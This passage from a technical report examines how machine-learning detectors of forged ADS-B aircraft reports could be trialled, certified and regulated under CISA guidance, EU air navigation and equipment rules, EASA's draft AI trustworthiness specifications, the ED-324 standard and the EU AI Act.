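A detector that needs 50 reports also can't judge a new track for its first eight minutes. A false aircraft that appears in the middle of a sector would go unchecked for that long, and so would genuine aircraft entering the provider's coverage. Shorter sequences might help. The transformer's classifier for false headings worked best with 20 reports, which take just over three minutes to collect, but Ngamboé and colleagues used 50 for all the classifiers so that they could combine them.

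Processing time matters more if the tracker holds back each report until the detector has approved it. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in 7.26 seconds, so the display would show it about a nautical mile behind its real position. If the detector failed, it could also block the data altogether. It is safer to run the detector alongside the tracker, show each report immediately and mark it later if necessary.

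Slow processing also limits how many aircraft one computer can cover. If each aircraft sent one report every 10 seconds, a program that took 7.26 seconds per report could keep up with only one aircraft. A centre with 170 aircraft would need about 124 copies of the program, unless it could process many sequences together. Ngamboé and colleagues did not optimise their software for speed, so processing time is probably the easiest part of the delay to reduce.

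### What the security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, is voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure in general. It is joint guidance from nine agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

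It advises owners to check whether an established tool would meet their needs before considering a newer, more complicated one. For a surveillance provider, that means trying radar comparison and the tracker's own tests first.

If the provider does need a learned detector, the guidance's preferred design has the operational network push data out to it. The detector should have no standing access back in, so that an intruder who takes it over can't use the same connection to reach the radars. This design works very well for analysing recordings and sending alarms to analysts. Showing a warning on the controller's display is harder, because the warning has to travel back into the operational network. The provider could run the detector inside that network, or add a second one-way link that accepts only a track number and a warning code.

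CISA and its partners also want a person to take part in decisions about active control. They warn that problems with a system that directly influences control "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Automatic removal from the tracker affects control only indirectly, by changing the information controllers use to direct aircraft, but the same caution should apply. Owners should be able to return to conventional automation or manual work, and should set thresholds for doing so in advance. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

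Under the guidance, owners should know how often the system will miss real events and raise false alarms, and should compare the false alarms with the base rate of real events. Few published ADS-B studies give a provider enough information to do this. The guidance also doesn't set an acceptable rate, so two providers could both follow it and reach very different decisions.

### Introducing a detector in stages

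CISA recommends testing first on purpose-built equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. For a surveillance detector, the safest first step in production is to run it silently, so that it receives live data and records its alarms but only a trial team sees them. Controllers and analysts work as before. The trial team needs a direct line to the duty engineer in case the detector finds a real attack.

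Silent running shows how many false alarms the detector raises on the provider's own traffic. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for small tests, it takes three months with no false alarms to show that the rate is below one a month. A full year would also cover both summer and winter schedules.

A trial on live traffic alone is almost no test of detection, because there will probably be no attacks during it. The team can add forged data to a parallel copy of the traffic, as long as that copy never reaches a controller. Even if the detector finds all of 60 independent test attacks, it could still miss 5% of similar attacks.

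A provider should write down the conditions for advancing and withdrawing before the trial begins, when nobody has a result to defend. The figures below are examples, and each provider would need to set its own.

| Stage | Advance when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The detector has run for a year, raised at most five alarms a day and found the test attacks within two minutes | Equipment or software changes make the results out of date |
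| Alarms to analysts | Staff have found the cause of nine alarms in ten within ten minutes, day and night, for six months | A shift can't investigate all its alarms, or the detector misses its hourly test |
| Warnings in one sector | Controllers have handled true and false warnings safely in a simulator and then in service | A false warning contributes to a loss of separation |
| Automatic removal of one source | No later stage | Any genuine aircraft disappears |

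Many providers would have good reason to stop at the second stage. Each later stage makes the effects of a failure worse, so the software needs a higher assurance level. Neighbouring centres may need a say too, because ICAO asks providers to notify them of planned changes to a system used across a shared boundary.

The duty engineer should be able to switch the detector off without waiting for a manager or the vendor. Switching it off should notify the controllers and analysts who use it and set a date for review. The review date matters because the FAA's temporary change to the warning at Guam lasted two and a half years.

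Once withdrawn, the detector can return to silent running while engineers look for the fault. The radar comparison and the tracker's tests have to keep working during this time, so they should run on separate equipment and never depend on the detector's output. Staff also need practice working without the detector. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A provider could guard against this by switching the detector off for one planned shift a month.

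## How a learned detector fits existing certification

European rules require the provider to assess how adding a detector would change its operation, and the equipment may also need an approval. Neither the assessment rules nor the approval rules have specific requirements for machine learning, so the evidence a detector needs depends mainly on what its mistakes could do to aircraft.

### Assessing the change

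*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires air navigation service providers to assess any change to their "functional system", which EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024) define as the combination of procedures, people and equipment that performs a function. A detector can therefore change the functional system even if it sends nothing back to the radars. If the provider adds a procedure requiring engineers to disconnect a radar after an alarm, it has to assess that procedure too.

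According to EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), the provider must notify its competent authority, usually the national regulator, of every planned change, including those it considers irrelevant to safety. It must also inform other providers that the change affects. The authority then decides whether to review the provider's argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the argument is. A detector that only alerts analysts would have minor consequences but an unfamiliar argument, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether to review it. If the authority reviews the change, the provider must wait for approval.

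An air traffic control provider that changes its system must identify the hazards, set safety criteria, analyse the risks and show that the changed system will meet the criteria. It must also specify what it will monitor afterwards to show that the system still meets them. This monitoring suits learned detectors, because drift can make them less accurate long after approval. The provider could monitor, for example, the number of alarms per shift and the detector's response to known false tracks.

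The criteria may be quantitative, qualitative or both, and the European Commission leaves the choice to be made locally. Two providers could therefore buy the same detector and hold it to different limits.

A company that supplies surveillance data but doesn't control traffic has to do a safety support assessment instead. It must show that its service will behave only as specified, in the specified context. For a learned detector, this could be harder than analysing collisions, because nobody can fully specify how the detector will behave.

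### Approving the equipment

Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 divides ground equipment into three groups, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the approval of the organisations that design or produce it. The examples in the table come from *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025), a presentation of guidance that EASA was then proposing.

| Approval | Who issues it | What it covers | Examples |
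|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | EASA | Controller–pilot communications, and equipment used to separate aircraft or prevent collisions | Trackers, conflict alerts |
| Declaration of design compliance | An approved manufacturer | Ground-to-ground communications, navigation and surveillance | Radars, ADS-B receivers |
| Statement of compliance | The provider, or an approved manufacturer at its request | Other equipment that supports air traffic services | Stand-alone recorders |

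Under the proposed guidance, equipment with functions from more than one group needs the strictest of the approvals that apply to those groups. A tracker with a built-in detector would therefore need an EASA certificate, but the certificate wouldn't necessarily cover the detector. A manufacturer may add functions that EASA doesn't certify if it shows that they don't interfere with the rest. Garcia-Chico explains that the manufacturer describes these functions but doesn't have to demonstrate their compliance. A provider could therefore buy a certified tracker containing a detector whose performance EASA had never examined. A detector that deleted reports couldn't be added this way, because it would interfere with tracking.

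A separate monitor might not need equipment approval, because the proposed guidance limits the rules to equipment that providers use directly in their services and whose failure would immediately interrupt or degrade those services. A monitor that reads a copy of the data doesn't seem to meet that description. If it did need approval, a statement of compliance would probably be enough. EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material for statement* (2023) contain specific requirements for six kinds of system, such as departure management, but none for intrusion detectors. Only the general requirements on software, hardware, failures, security and operating environment would apply, and these don't set a detection or false-alarm rate.

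The strictest approvals are not yet compulsory. Until 12 September 2028, a provider may put any of this equipment into operation with a statement of compliance. After that, EASA will treat the equipment as certified or declared unless its own evaluation, due by September 2030, finds that the equipment does not meet the requirements. A provider could therefore install a report-deleting detector before EASA had evaluated it, although the provider would still have to assess its safety.

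Small developers may find the later rules harder to meet, because EASA can certify equipment only after approving the organisation that designs it. A university team with a good detector would probably need an established manufacturer as a partner.

In the United States, the FAA runs most air traffic control, so it largely approves its own systems. Its Air Traffic Organization assesses changes under an internal safety management system, and a separate FAA office oversees that work. No outside body like EASA has to certify the equipment. Security follows a separate federal process based on National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance, which GAO used in its audit. A detector proposed for American use would raise similar questions about failure and evidence, but most would come from within the organisation that wanted to use it.

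### How the effect of failure sets the level

An assurance level determines how much evidence developers must produce to show that they built the software correctly. EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material for certification* (2023) calls for a level that matches how severe the effects of a failure would be, and names two standards that can help in choosing it.

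The first is ED-109A, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2012), published by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics. The American version is DO-278A. ED-109A has six levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6, which requires no assurance evidence. The second is EUROCAE's ED-153, *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009), which has four levels, from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4.

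A stricter software assurance level (SWAL) means more reviews and tests, and more checking by people who didn't write the software. CEN (2013), the European standards organisation, requires these independent checks mainly at SWAL 1 and 2. The level doesn't directly set how accurate the software must be, so a detector built to SWAL 1 could still miss half of all attacks if its requirements allowed that.

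EUROCAE assumes that the provider has assessed the whole system, including people and procedures. The level the software must meet then depends on how severe the effect of a software failure would be and how likely that effect is to follow. If an accident would very possibly follow, the software needs the strictest level. If radar or the controller would probably prevent the accident, a lower level may be enough. The same program could therefore need a stricter level over the ocean than near an airport with three radars.

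EASA expects developers to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis. They consider each way a function could fail, such as producing late, missing or wrong information, and trace the effect on the next part of the system. If they can't identify exactly how something would fail, they should assume the worst credible effect. This rule is demanding for a neural network, because its developers can seldom predict which flights it will misclassify.

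Providers have some freedom in how they meet these requirements. Regulation 2017/373 repealed an older regulation that had made a software assurance system a legal duty. EASA then proposed to carry over the substance of the older regulation as "acceptable means of compliance", which providers may replace with an equally good method. In its *CRD to NPA 2017-10*, a collection of comments and replies, EASA explains that several stakeholders, especially authorities, had asked for the extra material. CANSO objected that the weakness these stakeholders perceived probably came from the complexity of the rules, which more material would not fix. The freedom to use other methods leaves room for a developer to propose new kinds of evidence for a learned component.

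### One detector at two levels

A learned detector for ADS-B reports could either read a copy of the data and alert analysts, or delete suspect reports before they reach the tracker. No authority has published a ruling on either version, so the approvals and levels below are inferences from the rules and standards.

| | Passive monitor | Active filter |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible effect of failure | Analysts miss an attack or investigate a harmless flight | A genuine aircraft disappears from the display and a collision follows |
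| Equipment approval | None, or a statement of compliance | EASA certificate |
| ED-153 level | SWAL 4, or none | SWAL 2 where ADS-B is the only source, perhaps SWAL 3 with radar |
| ED-109A level | AL5 or AL6 | AL2 or AL3 |
| Main evidence | Proof that it can't disturb operational systems, tests against its requirements, and procedures for handling alarms | Analysis of wrongful deletions, requirements traced to code, structural test coverage and, at the stricter level, more independent checking |

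The filter needs at least the same software assurance level (SWAL) as the tracker wherever a failure of either could have the same effect. SWAL 1 would be justified if nothing else was likely to prevent a collision, but controllers and collision avoidance equipment often would.

The monitor keeps its low assurance level only while people check its alarms before acting. If engineers routinely disconnected a radar on the strength of an alarm alone, a false alarm could affect traffic, and the provider would have to reassess the monitor.

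A version that marks tracks on the controller's display would fall between the two. EASA's list of the data that tracking equipment must produce includes the accuracy and integrity of each position, but no mark for suspected forgery. The manufacturer might try to add the mark as an extra function outside the certificate, but that would be hard to defend if controllers were expected to widen separation in response to it.

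A provider could lower the assurance level required of the learned detector by limiting what it can do. A small conventional program between the detector and the tracker could block any deletion that would leave an aircraft without an independent source. Developers would have to build this program to the stricter level, but they could test it thoroughly because it would contain only a few conditions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, assesses a similar technique for aircraft called run-time assurance.

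The provider would have to prove that the conventional program prevented the dangerous effect. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA doesn't allow a lower assurance level just because a learned component is a small part of a larger system. For now, EASA also won't accept learned components on aircraft at the two strictest levels. If it took the same view of ground equipment, it would reject a learned filter at AL2, which corresponds to the second-strictest level for aircraft.

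### Where a learned model breaks the usual method

In conventional assurance, engineers write down what the software should do, programmers turn each requirement into code, and testers show that the code does what it should and nothing else. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, describe where this process fails for learned software on aircraft. ED-109A closely follows the airborne standard, so the same problems arise for software on the ground.

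#### Requirements traced to code

Suppose a detector is required to raise an alarm when an aircraft's ADS-B and radar positions differ by more than a mile. In conventional code, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the positions and ask why any other line exists. A neural network has numbers produced by training in place of those lines. The encoder in Chevrot and colleagues' detector reduces 150 input values to 10 overall. One simple layer doing the same would contain 1,510 such numbers (150 × 10 weights and 10 offsets), and nobody could point to the ones that detect a slow change in altitude.

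Developers can still trace a model to the data and settings they used to train it. This helps them investigate a mistake, but it doesn't show that every parameter in the model serves a requirement.

#### Structural test coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if the positions differ by more than a mile and the radar report is recent. Covering both outcomes takes two tests. The strictest level also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If the testers forget the case of an old radar report, coverage at that level will be below 100%.

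A neural network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The figure is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't measure how the network would treat a helicopter, a thunderstorm or an attack that nobody had tested.

#### A complete specification

Developers use machine learning largely because they can't write down everything that makes traffic suspicious. They can instead specify performance targets, such as finding 95% of a defined set of attacks within a minute and raising no more than five false alarms a day. Testers can check whether the detector meets these targets, but the targets don't specify whether it should flag any particular flight.

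More testing can make up for some of this at low levels of risk, but not for an active filter. To show that wrongful deletions happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the provider would need 300,000 hours without one, by the 3 ÷ n rule. That would take about 34 years at a single centre, or about 19 months if the filter ran silently at all 22 of the FAA's en route centres. Conventional assurance exists partly because tests alone can't easily show that failures are this rare, and a learned model weakens the other evidence that assurance normally relies on.

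#### Fixed configuration and retraining

A provider has to know exactly which version of the software it is running. A learned detector can meet this requirement if its developers freeze the model after training and store the weights as a controlled file. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals for aircraft will cover only such fixed models, not those that continue to learn in service.

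The difficulty comes when traffic changes and the model is retrained. Retraining may alter all 1,510 numbers in the simple layer above without changing any code. The new model may catch more attacks overall but miss one that the old model caught, so the developers have to repeat the tests. Strictly, the silent trial would also have to start again.

These problems matter less at lower assurance levels. ED-109A requires structural coverage only at AL1 to AL3, and at AL5 developers mainly test the software against its high-level requirements. A passive monitor at a low level therefore avoids many of these problems. For uses that require higher assurance, the American research report recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and EASA is developing "learning assurance" to cover data and training.

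### Security rules that call for detection

Since 22 February 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/203, known as Part-IS, has required air navigation service providers to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. They must have measures to detect incidents and vulnerabilities, respond to them and recover. The detection measures must identify departures from a predetermined baseline of normal performance and trigger a warning. Regulation 2023/1769 extends Part-IS to approved manufacturers of ground equipment.

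This pushes providers towards intrusion detectors. Comparing data with a baseline is close to what a detector trained on normal traffic does, but a limit on connection attempts and the tracker's chi-square test also make that comparison. Part-IS doesn't require machine learning, and it doesn't set a minimum detection rate, a maximum number of false alarms or a test that a detector must pass. Providers have to measure how effective their security management is, but they choose the indicators.

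ED-205A, EUROCAE's *Process Standard for Security Certification and Declaration of ATM ANS Ground Systems* (2022), gives a process for assessing whether ground systems are secure enough for use, including how an attack would affect safety and the service. A manufacturer could use it to examine whether an intruder could take over the detector or tamper with its training data. A good result would show that the detector was well protected, but not that it detects attacks.

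EASA's equipment specifications are weaker still on detection. They require at least one of four groups of security measures, which cover isolation, authentication, records of configuration and security events, and protected interfaces. Under a literal reading, a manufacturer could meet that minimum with a firewall and no means of detecting an intruder.

It is therefore much easier for a provider to show that it has a detection measure than to show that the measure works. The lack of a prescribed method is partly sensible, because a small airport and a national control centre need different equipment. But it could also encourage providers to buy detectors just to satisfy an audit.

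### Frequent updates and slow approval

Security updates are harder to deliver promptly and test carefully when they also need approval. The rules already allow some urgent changes. For equipment under a statement of compliance, EASA expects the provider's procedure to cover immediate action on a safety or security problem, and gives security patches as an example. EASA can also issue a directive ordering providers to correct unsafe or insecure equipment. However, the manufacturer must propose the correction and get EASA's approval before sending out the instructions, so even a compulsory fix may take time.

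Routine updates are harder to certify. Idaho National Laboratory's workshop questions, mentioned earlier, included a scenario with three rule updates a week. If an authority chose to review each one and took 30 days, about 13 updates would be waiting at any time. A detector could be a month behind new attacks even if its developers responded within hours.

It is unclear whether retraining a detector needs a full approval. EASA classes a change to equipment under a statement of compliance as major if, among other things, it introduces new technology or alters what the software can do. The provider must then issue a new statement. For a minor change, the provider only has to record and justify the change, update the documents and confirm that the equipment still complies. A developer could argue that retraining on recent traffic is minor because the detector's purpose and code remain the same.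 An authority could reply that the new weights alter what the software can do, because they change what the detector recognises.

The best solution is probably to agree in advance on limits for changes to the detector. For certified equipment, a manufacturer can already agree with EASA on the minor changes it expects to make. A similar agreement for a detector could allow new weights if the inputs, the program and the permitted responses stayed the same, and the new model passed a fixed set of tests. Any other change would go through the normal process. The developers would have to keep some of the tests secret from the people who trained the model, or repeated retraining could gradually fit the model to the tests.

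This would work well for a passive monitor, because a bad update would mostly waste analysts' time until someone restored the old version. It would be much riskier for an active filter, because the first sign of a bad update might be an aircraft missing from the display.

### Whether existing rules are enough for a monitor

There is a good case for approving a passive monitor under today's rules. The provider can isolate it from operational systems, give it a low assurance level and test it against written requirements. It doesn't need a new data source, since EASA already requires tracking equipment to record and replay what it processes.

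The FAA has shown that a regulator can handle a simple learned function in this way. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it because a mistake would have little effect. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, using evidence about the network's design, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as working within the existing framework. The monitor's safety is easier to justify than the Collins network's, because the monitor's alarms don't go to a pilot or a controller. Its performance is harder to demonstrate, because Collins could compare its network with the conventional calculation it replaced, whereas nobody has a correct answer for every possible attack.

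The opposing view is that approval would not show whether the detector catches attacks, which is the most important question. Safety rules protect aircraft from the detector's failures, but missing an attack does aircraft no direct harm. A detector that never raised an alarm could therefore meet every requirement on interference, and it would fail only if there were also a detection requirement and someone tested it.

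The existing rules are strict enough for a passive monitor to enter service safely, and waiting for new ones would delay useful experience. But a provider shouldn't treat a statement of compliance, or the certificate of the tracker that contains the detector, as evidence that the detector works. Under EASA's guidance on statements of compliance, the purchase contract should address whether the manufacturer has tested the equipment's functions for their intended use. A provider could use that clause to demand test results from its own traffic.

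## The new aviation rules for machine learning

EASA is drafting rules for the learned component itself, covering where its data came from, how developers trained it and how it behaves on traffic it has never seen. The main draft is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness". According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the draft covers both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (without labels). It therefore applies to classifiers as well as autoencoders.

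The NPA builds on an EASA concept paper, a guidance document whose second issue came out in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which adds systems that run with little or no human intervention. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from written facts and rules.

### Where the drafts stand

None of this is binding yet. EASA published the NPA on 10 November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027. Comments on the concept paper closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page offers only the proposed version of the paper's third issue.

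A second proposal matters more to air navigation service providers, because it would write the general framework into the rules for individual parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists Regulation 2017/373, both regulations on ground equipment and Part-IS among the rules to amend. EASA planned to consult on the second proposal in the first quarter of 2026, but AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. Under the plan, the European Commission would adopt the resulting rules in 2027, which now looks optimistic. EASA also planned to consult on a further proposal, for areas such as aerodromes, at the end of 2026.

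A provider installing a detector today must therefore follow the existing rules. It could still use the drafts to decide what evidence to collect, since nobody can go back and record how a developer chose the training data.

### Which AI level a detector would have

EASA (2026) sets out four AI levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The levels describe how a system and its human user share the work, whereas an assurance level depends on the harm a failure could cause. The detectors in the last column are illustrations.

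| AI level | What the system does | Detector that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or a link to decisions | A program that counts odd reports for yearly statistics |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | An alarm to an analyst, or a warning on the controller's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Removal of suspect reports that a supervisor can reverse |
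| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention at the time | Removal that takes effect before anyone could reverse it |

A passive monitor fits level 1 better than level 0, because its user is the analyst, who reads the alarm and decides whether to call an engineer. A developer might still argue for level 0, because the monitor has no contact with controllers and no link to their decisions. The difference matters because the NPA covers levels 1 and 2, so a level 0 system would apparently fall outside it.

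Automatic removal of tracks is harder to classify. In the earlier example of two converging airliners, the controller had two minutes and 20 seconds to turn one of them. A supervisor with an "undo" button might take longer than that to notice that a track had disappeared. The provider could classify the arrangement as level 2, but it would work like level 3 in practice.

EASA separately suggests when AI-based tools used by approved organisations need qualification, the process of showing that users can rely on a tool. A tool may not need it if people fully and independently verify the outputs. If staff rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the developer should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk.

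This does not necessarily apply to a monitor whose alarms all go to an analyst, because the analyst verifies only part of the output. Nobody checks the hundreds of thousands of windows that the monitor classifies as harmless. If the provider relies on those classifications, for example by checking radar less often, it relies on unverified output. A second system could check those windows too, but if it did so reliably, the learned detector would add little.

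The suggestion fits better when a detector only sorts recordings for an investigator who will examine them all. It is also only a statement of approach in a conference paper, and a provider would need its authority's agreement before leaving out any evidence.

### What the applicant would have to produce

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and traffic flow management as uses of AI in air traffic management, but not intrusion detection, so a developer would have to adapt the general guidance. The table shows how EASA's themes and its suggested questions for applicants apply to a monitor that reads a copy of the ADS-B reports and alerts analysts.

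| Step | Evidence for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Who receives an alarm, what that person may do about it, and uses the provider must avoid |
| Operating domain | The airspace, receivers, traffic and weather in which the monitor must work, and its behaviour elsewhere |
| Data | The origin of every recording, reasons for leaving any out, labelling rules and protection against tampering |
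| Training and model tests | The settings used, results on unseen traffic and results when inputs change slightly |
| Installed software | Proof that the model on the provider's computers behaves like the one the developers tested |
| Explanation | Alarm messages that analysts have tried out, and stored inputs for later investigation |
| Human oversight | Staffing, training, responsibilities, and a way to override the monitor and recover from its mistakes |
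| Service | Limits for false alarms and missed test attacks, and the action to take when the monitor exceeds one |

#### The operating domain

EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a learned component must work. For the monitor, this might be one country's airspace above 10,000 feet, with a report from each aircraft at least every 10 seconds. Over the sea, where reports arrive less often, the monitor would have to mark aircraft as unchecked.

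Defining the domain takes more work than that example suggests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that developers have no further guidance on how to define it and proposes a standard table for doing so. Developers must then show that their data and tests cover the whole domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data points in each.

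The number of boxes grows quickly as conditions are added. If the developers describe the domain by eight conditions, such as altitude, season and traffic density, and divide each into five ranges, they get 5⁸, or 390,625 boxes. The day of American traffic in the earlier example had 616,000 windows, fewer than two per box on average, and most would fall into a small number of common boxes. Two more conditions would raise the total to nearly 10 million boxes. Some combinations are impossible, so the developers would also have to explain which empty boxes were impossible and which were gaps in the data.

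#### The data

Much of the published research would need better records to pass this step. Ngamboé and colleagues, for instance, discarded incomplete flights before training their networks. This is normal in research, but flights with missing reports are common at the edge of coverage. A developer seeking approval would have to justify leaving them out or state that the detector doesn't work there.

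The label "harmless" also needs evidence. Nobody has checked every flight in a year of recordings, so the label usually means that nobody noticed an attack. Comparing the recordings with radar data would provide much stronger evidence where radar coverage exists.

#### From training to the installed model

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, which adds a second V for data, training and tests of the trained model. Developers then turn the model into software for the provider's computers and test it again.

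The second round of tests matters because the conversion can change results. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 2.5, and the trained model gives a flight a score of 2.504. If the installed version rounds to two decimal places, the score becomes 2.50 and there is no alarm. An attacker who knew about the rounding could aim for a score just above 2.5, although the range of scores that would escape detection this way is very small.

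Developers also need evidence that the model generalises, meaning it performs about as well on new data as in tests, and that it is robust, meaning small changes in its input don't cause large changes in its output. For example, ordinary satellite navigation error might move every reported position by a few metres, and this shouldn't make an alarm appear or vanish. In a two-year study published by EASA (2024), Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined methods for showing both properties. The study also covered whether training data represent real conditions.

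Because tests can't cover every possible input, developers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input within a given range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The developers of an intrusion detector could try to prove that changing one altitude report by 25 feet never triggers an alarm on an otherwise normal flight, but they couldn't prove that the detector finds every attack, because they have no complete mathematical description of an attack. Larger networks are also much harder to verify.

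#### People and monitoring in service

EASA asks for explanations suited to the situation in which someone will use them. An accident investigator, for example, may need the exact inputs and model version, but these details would only slow down an analyst dealing with a live alarm. People still disagree about how much to accept from systems whose outputs can't be explained. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' association ECA calls black-box systems unsuitable.

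EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" for human oversight. If each American en route centre had 336 false alarms a day, as estimated earlier, one analyst spending five minutes on each would need 28 hours a day to check them. The applicant could name a responsible analyst for every alarm and still have no working oversight, so the evidence should include a workload trial.

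Monitoring needs limits that staff can act on. If a detector averages ten false alarms a day and they occur independently, chance alone would produce 20 or more on about one day in 290, so a day with 20 is a good reason to look for drift or a faulty sensor. But false alarms often cluster, so the provider would have to adjust the limit after watching real traffic.

### The industry standard, ED-324

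EASA's drafts describe what an applicant must show. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards organisation, is writing a standard with more detailed guidance on how to show it. EUROCAE will publish the standard as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

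The committee has not finished ARP6983 / ED-324. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, its members gave June 2026 as the target for publication. They were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The August 2025 draft has four limits that matter for a detector:

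- It covers only supervised learning. A classifier trained on labelled attacks would qualify, but an autoencoder trained on normal traffic probably wouldn't. A network that predicts the next report is a borderline case, because the next report serves as the right answer during training. Developers might call that supervised learning even though no one labelled anything.

- The model must stay fixed after training. A provider could still install a retrained version, with new evidence, but the detector couldn't keep learning from live traffic.

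- The standard stops at AL3 or SWAL 2. A passive monitor is well within this. For an active filter, the choice of scale could decide the matter, because a filter assessed at SWAL 2 would qualify and one assessed at AL2 would not.

- Information security and human factors are out of scope. EUROCAE plans a separate report on each, also by the end of 2026, but these will assess concerns and not set requirements.

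The first limit is a problem for intrusion detection because examples of real attacks are very scarce, and the gas pipeline experiments showed that classifiers can do very badly on attacks missing from their training data. A provider might therefore prefer an autoencoder, which EASA's NPA would cover but the first issue of the standard would not. The committee plans a second issue with more techniques. Until then, the developer of an autoencoder would have to agree on another method with the authority.

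The security limit is understandable in a first issue, since most aviation uses of machine learning don't face an opponent every day. An intrusion detector does, and an attacker may study its decisions, find inputs that it misses or tamper with the recordings used for retraining. Following ED-324 would not show that the detector can withstand these attacks, so the developer would also need a security assessment and a red-team test.

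### The American position

The FAA has issued initial guidance on certifying AI, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon in the group that helped develop EASA's NPA. The FAA's involvement makes it more likely that the two regulators will ask for similar evidence, but it doesn't commit the FAA to EASA's rules.

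So far, the FAA has worked more through individual projects, such as its agreement with Collins Aerospace over the neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. That suits simple, low-risk systems, because the regulator can look at one design and decide what evidence would be convincing. But it gives the next developer less guidance. ARP6983 could provide some of that guidance if the FAA accepts it.

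The FAA could also use EASA's questions about data, human roles and monitoring to assess a ground detector of its own, without waiting for American rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components. It handles aviation separately. Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to them.

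The EU changed the Act in 2026 through European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It adds the same instruction to seven articles of the aviation regulation, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out, and leaves aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place. It also postponed the high-risk duties, with the following dates from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*:

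| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, including some critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same current dates. Neither date is a direct deadline for an air traffic detector, because the aviation regulation is in Section B of Annex I, and most of the high-risk provisions don't apply directly to products covered by that section. An aviation developer would instead meet the requirements through EASA's rules, whenever those take effect.

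#### When a security detector becomes a safety component

Under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which seems to exempt a monitor that only alerts security analysts. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and can't create an exemption on its own. This one explains the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, which names road traffic but not air traffic, although the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives transport as an example of such infrastructure. EASA would probably interpret "safety component" similarly, but its rules for air traffic management don't yet settle the point.

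The word "solely" is harder to apply. Suppose a detector finds that satellite navigation spoofing has moved an aircraft's reported position by four miles. An analyst can treat the alarm as a security event. But if a controller also widens separation because of the alarm, the detector is helping to prevent collisions, and it is difficult to argue that its only purpose is cybersecurity.

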